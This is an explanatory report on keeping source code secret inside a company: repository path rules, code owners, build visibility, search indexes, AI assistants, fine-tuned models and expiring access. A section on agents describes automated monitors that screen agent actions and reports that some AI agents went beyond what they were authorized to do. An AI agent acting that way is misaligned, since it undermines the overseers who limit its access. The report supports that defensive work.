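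Subversion numbers commits across the whole repository. If revision 812 changed only `ranking`, which Ben cannot read, he sees only the revision number, but he can estimate when it happened from the dates of revisions 811 and 813. If it changed both files he can read and files he cannot, he also sees the author, the date and the readable files, but not the commit message.

Apache Subversion recommends avoiding commits that change both open and closed directories, which it calls annoying for people without full access. That advice conflicts with the main technical argument for a monorepo, which is that one commit can change a library and all its callers. Such a commit becomes mixed as soon as one caller is in a closed directory.

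Perforce is less strict. *Restrict access to changelists*, in Perforce's 2023 manual, says that by default every user can view any changelist (Perforce's name for a commit), even without access to its files. The company recommends a setting that restricts this. With that setting on, users without access see "no permission" in place of the description, according to Perforce's *p4 describe*. But a user who can list any one of the files can still read the whole description. If Carla changes `units` and `ranking` in one changelist and describes her new formula, Ben can read that description.

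Bugs in Subversion have also exposed the paths of closed files and the messages of commits that touched them. According to Apache Subversion's *mod_authz_svn fails to protect metadata*, the detailed log showed both in every release up to version 1.0.7. The project later found that users could read some hidden messages through a different command, but expected this to be rare because people seldom copy data from closed directories to open ones.

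A third bug, in versions 1.10.0 to 1.14.1, involved the same kind of copy. A user who could read the copy could also see the path of the closed original, according to Apache Subversion's *SVN authz protected copyfrom paths regression*. Versions 1.10.8 and 1.14.2 fixed this. The last two bugs did not expose the contents of any file, but the third appeared after Subversion's developers had been working on path rules for years, which supports King's doubts about adding such rules to Git.

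Error messages can also reveal that a closed directory exists. A post on the programming site earthli describes a Perforce command that failed with a message about a "protected namespace". According to the post, a file may have moved from a closed directory to an open one, so a request for its history leads back to a directory the user can't read.

Code review takes place in a separate tool, which may apply the rules incompletely. In the feature request *P4 Protects Should Hide File Comments Along With File Content*, a customer, aksassu, complained that SmartBear's review tool Collaborator could hide the contents of restricted Perforce files but not the comments on them. aksassu wrote that developers had to worry about exposing code by discussing it directly. A comment such as "why does price count for twice as much as rating?" reveals part of the formula.

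Builds are harder to restrict because the build server needs to read `ranking`. If Ana changes a function in `units` and the `ranking` build fails, the compiler will often print the line that caused the failure, with its file name. She needs that line to fix her change, but it comes from a directory she isn't allowed to read. The company can hide the log and make her ask the `ranking` team, or show her the log and accept that it reveals some of the code.

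The compiled program can reveal more than the company intends. Many compilers leave the names of functions and source files in their output to help with debugging, and the company has to remember to remove them. Python, in which AI developers write much of their training code, is a particular problem because its packages usually contain the source itself. A company can distribute only the compiled form, but freely available tools can often turn that back into something close to the original.

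## Code owners, build visibility and sparse checkouts do not keep code secret

Path rules and separate repositories stop an engineer from opening a restricted file, though other tools may still reveal parts of it. Many companies also use code owners, build visibility and sparse checkouts, which can look like read restrictions but leave every file readable.

Suppose the cooking company keeps its four projects in one Git repository that all forty engineers can read. It sets up each mechanism to single out `ranking`, and Ben, who works on `shopping`, has no special rights to `ranking`.

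| Mechanism | What it controls | What Ben can't do | Can Ben read `formula.py`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code owners | Whose approval a change needs | Change the formula without the `ranking` team's approval | Yes, on the hosting site or in his clone |
| Build visibility | Which code may depend on which | Use the formula in `shopping` without failing the build | Yes, in the same places |
| Sparse checkout and partial clone | Which files Git puts on a machine | Nothing, because he chooses the files himself | Yes, after one more command |

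### Code owners

GitHub and GitLab let a company name the owners of each directory in a file called CODEOWNERS. Google uses files named OWNERS for the same purpose. On GitHub, the cooking company could write:

```
*           @cooking/engineers
/ranking/   @cooking/ranking-team
/.github/   @cooking/admins
```

If several lines match a file, the last one applies, so the `ranking` team owns `formula.py`. When Ben opens a pull request (a proposed change) for that file, GitHub asks the team to review it. This request doesn't stop him from merging the change into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, he has to wait for one member of the team to approve only if an administrator has required the owners' approval for merging.

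Ben can read the formula the whole time, and he would need to read it to propose a sensible change. When he opens the file, GitHub also shows him who owns it, from which a thief would learn whose accounts can change it.

GitHub's documentation describes code owners as "individuals or teams that are responsible for code in a repository" and doesn't claim that the feature restricts reading. *Introducing code owners* (2017), GitHub's announcement of the feature, presents it as a way to request reviews automatically. GitLab's *Code Owners* describes its version as a way to define who has expertise in which part of the code. On GitHub, a person must already have write access to the repository to become an owner, so listing Ben in the file or leaving him out doesn't change his access.

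Even as protection against changes, code owners have gaps:

- GitLab doesn't require an owner's approval for a file that matches no line in CODEOWNERS.
- On GitLab, accounts with the right to push directly to a protected branch can skip the approval. Companies often give this right to automation and release tools.
- GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax. If the administrator mistyped the `/ranking/` line above, the first line would apply and any engineer could approve a change to the formula.
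- Someone can edit CODEOWNERS itself. The last line of the example prevents this if the company keeps the file in the `.github` directory. GitHub also uses the version of CODEOWNERS already in the shared code, so Ben can't remove the formula's owners in the same pull request that changes the formula.

To stop Ben from reading the formula, the company would have to move `ranking` into its own repository and limit access to the right accounts. At Google, Piper's access control lists restrict who can read code, separately from ownership. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* presents ownership as a safeguard for when developers change code they don't know well, so in that sense code owners help make open reading workable.

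### Why changes are easier to control than reading

Changes are easier to control because they affect other people only when they enter the shared code. Ben can edit his own copy freely, and the company needs to check his changes only when he merges them. It can also reverse a bad change later because the history keeps the old version, although a change that has reached customers may already have done harm.

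Meta can review some changes after they enter the repository because it can undo them. It can't undo someone reading the code, so a review of who has read the formula would come too late to keep it secret. Reading also has no single moment at which the company could check it.

Control over changes can still help to protect a secret. If the company keeps its access control lists as files in a repository, requiring an administrator to approve changes to those files stops Ben from adding himself to the readers of `ranking`.

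Owner approval can also protect the build server. Suppose the company has closed `ranking`, and the build server tests it together with `units`. Ben could add a line to a `units` test that prints every file the test can find, then look for the formula in the build log. Owner approval keeps that line out of the shared code. But many companies test proposed changes before anyone approves them, so the log may already contain the formula. To prevent this, the company would have to run tests of unapproved changes on a machine that can't read `ranking`.

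### Build visibility

Build visibility is a setting in the build software that limits which code may depend on which. Bazel, the open-source version of part of Google's build system, reads it from files named BUILD. Each BUILD file describes the targets in its directory, which are the items Bazel can build. The cooking company could write:

```
# ranking/BUILD
py_library(
    name = "formula",
    srcs = ["formula.py"],
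    visibility = ["//recipes:__pkg__"],
)

# shopping/BUILD
py_library(
    name = "shopping",
    srcs = ["list.py"],
    deps = ["//ranking:formula"],
)
```

The `visibility` line lets code in `recipes` use the formula. The last setting in the second file, which Ben wrote, makes `shopping` depend on the formula too. When he tries to build `shopping`, Bazel stops with an error because the formula isn't visible to `shopping`. Without a `visibility` line or a default for the whole directory, only other targets in `ranking` could use the formula.

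Bazel's *Visibility* describes visibility as a control on "who may depend on your target". "Who" refers to packages, which are directories with their own BUILD files, not to people. Ben can still open `formula.py`. He can also paste the formula into `list.py`, and Bazel will build it because `shopping` no longer depends on `ranking`.

He can build his original version by adding `--check_visibility=false`. Bazel's documentation allows this for prototypes but not for submitted code. A company could make its build server enforce visibility in every check, but Ben could still turn enforcement off on his own machine.

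To prevent unnecessary dependencies, Google made new programming interfaces private by default in 2011, so a team had to mark an interface explicitly before other teams could use it. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* recommends introducing such a rule as early as possible. The paper also reports that developers sometimes read the code behind an interface and come to rely on details its authors never meant to expose. Developers at Google can therefore still read a private interface unless an access control list also covers it.

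According to *Visibility*, from the documentation of Meta's build tool Buck2, visibility settings have a similar purpose: to discourage developers from "reaching across" a project to pull in more code. Buck2's `within_view` setting works in the opposite direction, limiting what a target may itself depend on.

Build visibility has some value for security because a company can use it to limit which programs call a dangerous function, such as one that deletes customer accounts. This works only if developers can't add their own directories to the list of allowed directories. The documentation of Claro, a small programming language that uses Bazel, therefore recommends combining visibility with CODEOWNERS, so that a code owner has to approve any change to the list.

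Build visibility also helps if a company later decides to restrict who can read a directory. The list in `ranking/BUILD` shows that only `recipes` may use the formula, so the company knows which team will need a compiled version. Restricting read access still requires a separate repository or a path rule.

### Sparse checkout and partial clone

An ordinary Git clone has two parts. The working directory contains the files that an engineer sees and edits, while a hidden folder named `.git` contains the objects from which Git can rebuild every version. A sparse checkout reduces the number of files in the working directory. A partial clone reduces the number of objects in the hidden folder. Ben can use both:

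```
git clone --filter=blob:none --sparse server:cooking
cd cooking
git sparse-checkout set shopping units
```

The first command downloads every commit and tree but leaves out the blobs (the file contents) until Git needs them. The third selects two directories, and Git downloads their current files. Ben's working directory now has no `ranking` folder. If he wants one, he types:

```
git sparse-checkout add ranking
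```

Git requests the missing blobs from the server, which sends them because Ben has read access to the repository. `formula.py` then appears in his working directory, as it would after an ordinary clone.

Git's documentation calls partial clone "a performance optimization" for very large repositories, whose clones can take hours or days and need more than 100 GiB of disk space. Its example is a repository with 500,000 directories and 3.5 million files in every commit, of which an engineer needs only a small part. Partial clone relies on the server having every object and supplying any that are missing. Git's documentation says sparse checkout is useful when a repository has many files but only a few matter to the current user.

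Ben's own machine stores the list of selected directories, so he can edit it or turn off sparse checkout. Git may also write files from outside the selection to his working directory during a merge, for instance to show him a conflict.

A sparse checkout without a partial clone adds no security. The main example in GitHub's *Bring your monorepo down to size with sparse-checkout* (2020) starts with a repository whose files are all present and reduces the working directory to 641 of them. Git removes the other files from the working directory, but their contents remain in `.git`, and anyone with the laptop can restore them without contacting the server.

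A partial clone gives some protection if Ben loses his laptop. If he has never opened `formula.py` or run a command that needed it, its contents aren't on the disk, and the thief can't download them if the company disables Ben's account in time. But the clone still includes all the file names, commit messages and hashes. Encrypting the disk protects these too, so a company worried about lost laptops should do that first.

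Partial clones give much less protection against an insider. Ben can make a full clone by leaving out the filter, or fetch the missing contents in bulk with `git backfill`. The company can't prevent either without cutting off engineers who need those files. It needs a separate repository, as Git's security advice recommends.

### Why the confusion persists

People understandably mistake these mechanisms for access control, since all of them use directory names, as the path rules in Subversion and Perforce do. CODEOWNERS also gives precedence to the last matching line, much as a Perforce protections table does when it contains exclusions. An administrator who has used Perforce could easily read the line for `/ranking/` as a rule about who may open the directory.

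The mechanisms also appear to refuse access. Ben sees a blocked merge, a failed build or a missing folder, and may conclude that he cannot read `ranking`. An honest engineer may then never try to open the file, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years, but someone who wants to steal the formula will try to open it.

The wording adds to the problem. Bazel's documentation uses "private" for code that every engineer can read, and its explanations of visibility settings begin with "Grants access to". GitLab's main example of code owners concerns a directory that contains "sensitive and important information", but the steps that follow only require approval for changes to the directory and don't stop people from reading it. An older edition of GitLab's *Code Owners* refers to the file's "granular permissions" and explains how to stop users not named in the file from pushing changes to certain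 paths, but these permissions only restrict writing.

Security checklists can make the same mistake easier. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the agency's secure software development framework, asks organizations to protect their software from tampering and unauthorized access. One of its tasks is to store code according to least privilege, so that only authorized people, tools and services have access. *Protect the Software (PS)*, a CD Foundation guide to tools that help with the framework, lists the code owner features of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket under that task.

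The listing is reasonable, because the framework suggests that code owners approve all changes, and least privilege covers changing code as well as reading it. But a company could set up CODEOWNERS, mark the task as done, and still let every engineer read all the code. GitHub's guide to the framework is clearer, listing repository permissions and code review as separate layers of security.

A company that is unsure whether `ranking` is closed can test it with an account that has no special rights. The tester should make a fresh, full clone and look for old versions of `formula.py` as well as the current one. An existing clone on the tester's machine may use a sparse checkout, which would hide the file and make `ranking` seem closed.

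## Search indexes and AI assistants that read across repositories

A test with an unprivileged account shows only whether the repository itself is closed. Many other tools read source code and store what they find, and none of them applies the repository's access list unless someone configures it to.

Suppose the cooking company has moved `ranking` into its own Git repository, which only Carla's team and a few programs can read. The formula could still be in:

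- a code search index, a processed copy of the source that makes it searchable
- an internal documentation site, if the company generates its pages from comments in the code
- a cache, where a tool keeps files so that it doesn't have to fetch them again
- an AI model that the company has trained on its own code

The company has to restrict each copy separately. The search index needs the most care because it lets Ben find the formula by describing what he wants, without having to guess which of the company's files contains it.

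### One question and two indexes

AI assistants often search by meaning instead of by exact words. A program first cuts the code into snippets and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. *GitHub Copilot for Your Codebase*, a proposal from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes such an index as a store of snippets prepared in advance for quick lookup.

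The cooking company's search tool has indexed all four projects, using an account that can read everything. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with two invented numbers each, part of the index looks like this:

```
file                  embedding        similarity to Ben's question
ranking/formula.py    ( 0.96, 0.28)    0.94
recipes/page.py       ( 0.28, 0.96)    0.80
shopping/list.py      ( 0.00, 1.00)    0.60
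units/convert.py      (-0.60, 0.80)    0.00
```

Ben asks the company's AI assistant why cheap recipes come first. The search tool converts his question into the embedding (0.80, 0.60) and compares it with each row by multiplying the first numbers, multiplying the second numbers, and adding the two products. For `formula.py` this gives 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.94.

If the tool ignores permissions, the rest is short:

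1. The tool selects the two most similar snippets, from `formula.py` and `page.py`.
2. It passes them to the AI model together with the question.
3. The model answers that price has a weight of 0.35.

Ben has learned part of the formula without connecting to the `ranking` repository. The server's log shows only that the search tool's account read the file, perhaps weeks earlier.

A tool that filters by permission takes a different path:

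1. The tool looks up which repositories Ben may read and finds `recipes`, `shopping` and `units`.
2. It discards every row from other repositories.
3. It selects the two most similar snippets that remain, from `page.py` and `list.py`.
4. The model answers that the page shows recipes in the order `ranking` returns them, so Ben has to ask Carla's team for the rest.

If the tool chose the two best snippets before filtering out closed files, Ben would get one result instead of two, which would suggest that a closed file matched his question. Filtering after the model has received the text is worse. Even if the company instructed the model not to discuss `ranking` with Ben, he could keep rephrasing his question until an answer revealed something about it.

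### Filtering at build time and at query time

The company can apply access rights when it builds the index or each time someone searches. The choice affects how long people can keep searching code after they lose access to it.

| Design | Delay after the company withdraws access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave closed code out of the index | Until the next build, if the code used to be open | The team that owns the code can't search it either |
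| Build a separate index for each group of readers | Until the tool updates its list of group members | More indexes to maintain as groups multiply |
| Build one index and store a copy of the permissions | Until the tool next updates its copy | The copy is always somewhat out of date |
| Build one index and ask the code host about every search | Almost none | Slower searches, and no searches when the host is down |

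Sourcegraph, a company that sells code search, stores a copy of the code host's permissions. According to Sourcegraph's *Permission syncing*, its software regularly fetches from the code host a list of the repositories each user can read and, separately, a list of the users who can read each repository. By default, every 15 seconds it schedules checks for the ten users whose permissions have gone longest without one.

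In Sourcegraph's example with 5,000 users, the software checks the access of ten users every 15 seconds, so it takes 125 minutes to check everyone. An administrator removes Alice from a repository at 15:02. If the software last checked her access at 12:58, it will detect the change within about a minute. If it last checked at 15:01, she may be able to search the repository for another two hours.

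This example assumes that the code host responds as fast as Sourcegraph sends requests. According to Sourcegraph, GitHub allows 5,000 requests an hour, with up to 100 results per request. Alice's colleagues can each read 300 repositories on average, so checking one colleague takes three requests, and checking all the colleagues takes 15,000 requests, or three hours at GitHub's limit.

Sourcegraph also warns that a full cycle might take 25 days for a company with 10,000 users, but the calculation mistakenly omits the division by 100 in Sourcegraph's own formula. With the division, checking every user takes 30,000 requests, or six hours, and checking every repository takes at least another six.

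Sourcegraph recommends webhooks, which make the delay much shorter because the code host sends a message as soon as someone changes a permission. A company can also disable a dismissed employee's search account immediately. The delay therefore matters most for people who change teams, because they keep their accounts and may lose access to only a few repositories.

Copied permissions can also be wrong in ways that waiting doesn't fix. Sourcegraph warns that it can't enforce repository permissions for a user whose search account isn't linked to their account on the code host. Sourcebot, another code search tool, documents the opposite error. When it gets a list of a repository's readers from Bitbucket, a code hosting service, it misses people who have access through a group. Those people may have to wait for access until Sourcebot checks their permissions individually. By Saltzer and Schroeder's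 reasoning about denying access by default, Sourcebot's error is safer.

The search tool adds accounts that attackers would want to steal. One reads every repository to build the index. Others belong to the tool's administrators, who bypass all permission checks, according to Sourcegraph's *Explicit permissions API*.

### When a copy outlives the original's openness

Web search engines also filter at build time, in a sense, because they copy what the public can read on the day they visit. In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, an Israeli security company, saw a claim on LinkedIn that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. As they describe in *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the repository in question had once been public. By then, GitHub returned a "not found" error for it, but Microsoft's search engine Bing still had copies of its pages.

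Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub's coding assistant, could draw on Bing's copies. Lasso (2025) identified 20,580 repositories that had become private or disappeared but whose contents were still available this way. They belonged to 16,290 organizations, which Lasso says included IBM, Google, PayPal and Microsoft.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching "acceptable", according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025). Bing stopped showing links to its cached pages in December 2024, but Lasso found that Copilot could still retrieve the data from the cached copies, which remained in place.

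Calling these repositories private, as Lasso does, makes the finding sound worse than it was. Anyone could have copied them while they were public, and nothing in the finding shows that Copilot got past GitHub's permissions. Microsoft's answer is reasonable for a company that published code deliberately, but it is little help to one that made a repository public by mistake for an afternoon. That company can replace any passwords and access keys in the code, but it can't make an exposed algorithm secret again.

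The same thing can happen inside a company. If the cooking company kept `ranking` open for its first year and then closed it, any index, documentation page or cache from that year may still contain the formula.

### GitHub Copilot's index and exclusions

GitHub Copilot is designed to read private repositories. When an engineer starts a conversation about a repository, GitHub automatically indexes it, which can take up to a minute if the repository is large. Later updates usually take seconds. Copilot Chat and the Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks, can use the index. GitHub promises not to train models on indexed repositories.

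GitHub builds this index once per repository, and users sign in with their GitHub accounts to use it, according to Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*. Presumably GitHub then checks whether the account can read the repository, since it has no read permissions for individual parts of one.

Copilot can also index code stored outside GitHub, but it uploads that code to GitHub. The feature is off until an owner of the organization or enterprise enables it. A company that keeps its most sensitive code on its own servers should probably leave it off.

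Two features added in 2026 let one account find more with a single question. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, Copilot can now search by text across GitHub repositories and whole organizations, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub's *Semantic issue search in Copilot Chat* (2026) announced an index of issues, the bug reports and requests that engineers attach to a repository. If Carla once complained about the price weight in an issue on `recipes`, Ben can find her complaint without knowing which words she used.

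Administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, a feature GitHub calls content exclusion. If `ranking` were still a directory in the shared repository, its administrator could add this line to the settings:

```
- "/ranking/**"
```

Copilot would then not make suggestions inside `formula.py`, use its contents in suggestions or chat answers elsewhere, or include it in automated code reviews. If the file is already indexed, GitHub filters the data before passing it to Copilot Chat.

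The content exclusion rule applies to Copilot and not to particular people, so Carla loses Copilot's help with her own formula while Ben can still open the file. Content exclusion therefore can't replace read permission. It is meant to keep code away from an AI system even when the person using that system is allowed to read it.

It has gaps even for that purpose:

- The editor may pass on information about an excluded file, such as the definition of a function that other code uses, according to GitHub.
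- Exclusions don't apply to symbolic links (files that point to other files) or to repositories on remote file systems.
- A new rule can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor that is already open, according to GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*.

The largest gap in GitHub Copilot's content exclusion concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and open files themselves. Content exclusion became generally available in editors in November 2024, according to GitHub's *Copilot content exclusion is now generally available in IDEs* (2024). In late August 2026, GitHub still listed agent mode in editors and the Copilot CLI, a command-line tool, as unsupported. The CLI and the separate Copilot app began to follow exclusions in September 2026, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), which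 doesn't mention agent mode in editors.

Before the change, a reply on Microsoft Tech Community, Microsoft's discussion site, advised companies to treat the CLI and agent mode as having a developer's permissions and to keep sensitive data out of their reach. This is still good advice, but one of the reply's suggestions, listing secret files in `.gitignore`, only keeps them from being committed by accident. An agent on the same machine could still open them.

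### Assistants with their own accounts

A company that builds its own assistant has to decide whose rights the assistant uses. The easiest option is to create a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and let it read everything. If the cooking company's assistant uses an account named `assistant` that can read all four projects, the server checks that account's rights instead of Ben's whenever Ben asks a question. Because `assistant` may read `ranking`, the server sends the file.

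Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Everyone who can talk to the assistant can in effect read what it can read, so people who aren't on the short access list for `ranking` can still learn the formula.

The company can avoid this by having the assistant pass on Ben's credentials with each request. The server then applies its usual rules to Ben, and the log records his name. This is slower than searching a prepared index, so large systems tend to combine one index with a filter. Passing on credentials also doesn't help if Carla asks a question in a chat channel that Ben reads. The assistant would have to limit its answer to what everyone in the channel may see.

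An assistant limited to its user's permissions can still have more access than it needs. In 2024, DevClass reported that Copilot's editor extension had begun asking for read and write access to users' repositories. Tyler Leonhardt, an engineer working on the extension, explained that it needed to use a search service and that GitHub offered no read-only permission. Users who agreed gave a search feature the right to change their private code. This satisfied need-to-know, since the extension could reach only what its user could reach, but it clearly violated least privilege.

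### Models trained on closed code

An index has a row for each snippet, so the company can remove one or hide it from Ben. But a model stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, and each piece of training text changes a great many of them slightly, so there is no particular set of weights for `formula.py` that the company could remove or hide.

Suppose the cooking company takes an existing model and trains it further on all four projects, a process called fine-tuning. Carla and Ben then use the same weights. If Ben types `price_weight =` and pauses, the model may complete the line with `0.35`. It may not, since models are more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in training than a line that appeared once. The company can test for this by trying various prompts, but if none of them extracts the formula, a better prompt still might.

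Researchers have developed methods for removing chosen material from trained models. Even a perfect method would not solve this problem, because it would remove the formula for Carla as well as Ben. The company could instead:

- train only on code that everyone who uses the model may read
- admit only people who may read all the training code
- train a shared model on open code, then train a small set of additional weights on `ranking` and load it only for Carla's team

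If Carla's team has separate weights, the company can use an ordinary access list again, since those weights are a file like any other. But it has to decide before training which code is closed. If it closes a directory afterwards, it needs to train a new model without that directory and delete the old one.

Searching an index is therefore the better choice for code whose readers change often. Fine-tuning suits code that nearly everyone may read, as at Google, where Kini and colleagues tested their customized model. In May 2024, GitHub listed fine-tuned models as a coming addition to Copilot, so companies other than the largest have had to think about this too. An AI developer also has to be careful because customers might be able to extract an algorithmic secret if code containing it got into the training data of a model the developer sells.

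### Agents as readers

An AI agent's account can open a file as a person's can. Agents already make up a large share of file readers at some AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes measures of how well the company oversees agents on its systems. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

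Some AI assistants need to read code across many repositories. In June 2026, an automated reviewer based on Anthropic's model Claude was checking every proposed code change at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a reviewer sees changes to even the most sensitive code.

Anthropic says that an automated monitor screens every action by these agents before it takes effect. The monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

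These figures cover what agents do but don't show how much code each agent may read. A monitor may let an agent open `formula.py` because opening a file looks harmless, even if the agent's task has nothing to do with `ranking`. Read permissions limited to the agent's task would block the request without any assessment of whether it is harmful. AI developers seem to have published little about how they set such permissions for their internal agents, apart from general accounts of the enclaves that hold their most sensitive material.

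Developers have reason to limit what AI agents can read. In 2026, some agents went beyond what their developers had authorized, and in September OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorized behavior, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. An agent can also leak code without doing anything unexpected or unauthorized. If it reads `ranking` to investigate a bug and then edits `recipes`, it may describe the formula in a comment that all forty engineers can see.

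A sensible rule would let an agent read a file only if the person who started the agent may read that file and the task requires it. If Ana asked an agent to change a function in `units`, the agent would get an account that could read the three open projects and would expire when the task ended. Agents working on `ranking` would have their own accounts, which could not write anywhere else.

Need-to-know is in one respect easier to apply to AI agents than to people. An agent starts with a written task, which the company can use to judge what code it needs, whereas an engineer may work on five things in a week. An agent also doesn't ordinarily carry code from one task to the next unless the company gives it a shared memory, which would then need its own access list.

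But people could not approve exceptions by hand at Anthropic's scale. If each of 30,000 agents requested access to one more directory a day and each request took a minute to review, the reviews would take 500 hours a day. A company would have to automate most of these decisions, and a program that grants nearly every request adds little protection.

Transcripts need the same restrictions as the code. An agent's transcript can include any file the agent opened, so people who review transcripts may see code they couldn't open in the repository. If Carla's agent prints `formula.py` and the company stores all transcripts in one searchable place, Ben has another way to find the formula.

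Agents may also make closed code less inconvenient. When Ana's change to `units` breaks `ranking`, an agent with access to `ranking` could update the calls she can't see and tell her only that the tests now pass. Carla's team would still have to review the edit but wouldn't have to write it.

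## Access that expires

An AI agent's account can expire when its task ends, but an engineer usually keeps one account for years and gains access rights with each new project. An entitlement is one account's standing right to reach one resource, such as Carla's right to read `ranking`. Entitlement sprawl is the build-up of entitlements that people no longer need.

Suppose a company much larger than the cooking company has 1,000 restricted directories, and its managers give an engineer named Priya access to 12 more each year as she moves between projects. If nobody ever removes her access, she can read 48 directories after four years, although she may be working in only two or three. If access to each directory instead expires after 90 days, she can read about three at a time (12 × 90/365), however long she stays.

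A thief who takes over Priya's account can therefore read 48 directories if access never expires and three if it does. If the company has 1,000 engineers with the same history as Priya, expiry also cuts the average number of readers per directory from 48 to three.

### How rights pile up

Much of the research on access sprawl comes from banks, where auditors check who can do what. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a field study that Sinclair, Smith and colleagues presented in 2007, describes visits to several banks, including three weeks with the security group of an investment bank. Staff joked that one could trace a person's career from their access rights, which seldom shrank after a promotion or transfer. New arrivals added to the problem because they often asked for the same rights as whoever in the department had the most.

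Old access rights can be more dangerous in combination than separately. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a clerk who moves to a job in which he can edit the records of checks but keeps the right to write them. A roughly similar problem can arise with code when a company splits a valuable method across four directories so that few people see all of it. An engineer who has worked on each directory in turn, and kept access to them, may be able to read the whole method.

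People at the banks in the field study cited cases in which 50 to 90% of those with access to a particular data store also had access to information they no longer needed. The Schneier on Security blog post *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) turned this into an estimate that 50 to 90% of employees in large organizations have too much access. The field study supports only the claim about particular data stores, and its evidence for that is secondhand.

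Newer figures are more precise, but they don't measure access to source code:

- Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions of 789 open-source cloud applications with what their code needed. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two, but that average depends heavily on developers who granted every permission of some kind at once. These permissions belong to programs, so the study shows how broadly people grant rights at the start and not how employees accumulate them.
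- Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) says that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their permissions in business applications unused over 90 days. Oso sells software that controls permissions, so this is a vendor's figure. It also includes people who did nothing at all in an application. Among those who did something, 83% went unused.

Unused access may still be necessary, since someone may need it only for an annual report. Oso's 96% is also the wrong measure for source code, because it counts permission to read documents as fully used once a person opens one of them. Oso separately found that workers opened 9% of the records they could reach, which is more relevant to how much code an engineer needs to see.

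### Access reviews

The traditional remedy is an access review, in which someone confirms or removes each existing access right. According to GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, the company's security compliance team runs the reviews, each system's owner checks the entitlements, and the owner or the IT staff removes any that shouldn't be there.

Access reviewers seem to revoke too few rights. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of access rights in mid-sized and large organizations was excessive, and the average guess was 22.8%. They compared this with an earlier case study of one organization, where reviewers revoked 1.2% of rights. If both figures applied to one company, its reviewers would catch about one unneeded right in 19. But the 22.8% figure is a guess, the two figures don't describe the same organizations,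 and two of the four authors work for a vendor in this field.

The reasons they give are convincing anyway. Reviewers face very long lists, often don't understand what a permission does, and have other work that matters more to them.

Baumer and colleagues also had 102 participants, mostly students, review access for an invented marketing department. Some saw every decision preset to "accept", some saw "reject", and some saw no preset. The presets saved time and changed how many rights people revoked, but the researchers concluded that presets alone were not enough to improve decisions overall.

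A deliberate review can remove much more access. One at the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied cut most employees' active entitlements by 30 to 50%. The reviewers first asked employees to give up what they didn't need, which alone reduced their access to applications by 15%. Some gave up access they needed, because the descriptions were unclear or one application depended on another without their knowing. The reviewers also had to work from a snapshot, since one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 organizational changes within a few months.

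Reviewers can save time by checking low-risk access less often than high-risk access. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, suggests reviewing high-risk transactions quarterly and read-only access once a year. That schedule makes sense for a payment system, where the main danger is fraud, but it is backwards for `ranking`, because the main danger there is that someone reads the code.

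### A grant from request to removal

With just-in-time access, a company grants access on request for a stated task and withdraws it automatically after a set time. Old rights therefore lapse unless someone renews them, so their removal doesn't depend on a reviewer.

Suppose some recipes are missing from shopping lists and Ben suspects a fault in `ranking`, which has its own repository. The repository's access list includes a group, `ranking-readers`, and a program manages who belongs to it.

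1. Ben requests read access for seven days and gives the number of the bug report as his reason.
2. The program checks the request against the company's rules, for instance that the bug report is open and assigned to Ben. Google Cloud's *Temporary elevated access* describes service accounts and AI agents that approve requests by checking tickets in this way.
3. If the rules require a person's approval, the program asks Carla. She can approve, refuse, or answer Ben's question so that he no longer needs the code.
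4. The program adds Ben to `ranking-readers` with an end date.
5. It logs the request, the reason, Carla's decision and the dates.
6. After seven days the program removes Ben, unless Carla has approved a renewal. Sourcegraph's *Engineering IAM Model for GCP* describes the same ending for temporary access to the company's cloud systems.

The company's search tools have to drop Ben as well, and their copies of the permissions may be hours out of date.

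GitHub runs a similar process in Git. According to its *Introducing Entitlements* (2022), the company keeps its access lists as files in a repository, and employees request access by opening a pull request that adds their name. Their manager reviews it, and the Git history records the decision. An entry can have an expiry date, and a scheduled program can open a new pull request when high-risk access is due for re-approval. In 2022 the system covered more than 500 internal services and thousands of teams on GitHub.com, so it evidently governed access to code too.

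GitHub also generates groups from its staff records, for example by manager and business function. An employee who changes departments automatically loses the rights that came with the old group. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* similarly requires the company's suppliers to disable credentials within one business day of a transfer or termination. Such rules don't remove an engineer's old access when she finishes one project and starts another under the same manager, but expiry dates eventually do.

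Google has described the strictest system in detail, but it protects running services rather than source code. These services run under identities called production roles, and a role's members can read, change or delete its service's data. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, staff are not standing members of many of these roles but are eligible to request temporary membership. Someone who needs access gives a business reason, a second person approves, and the membership typically lasts less than a day. Google audits these grants partly to find out which new tools would make them unnecessary. The cooking company could review its own grants for a similar purpose. If engineers on `shopping` keep asking to read `ranking`, the maintainers of `ranking` probably need to write better documentation.

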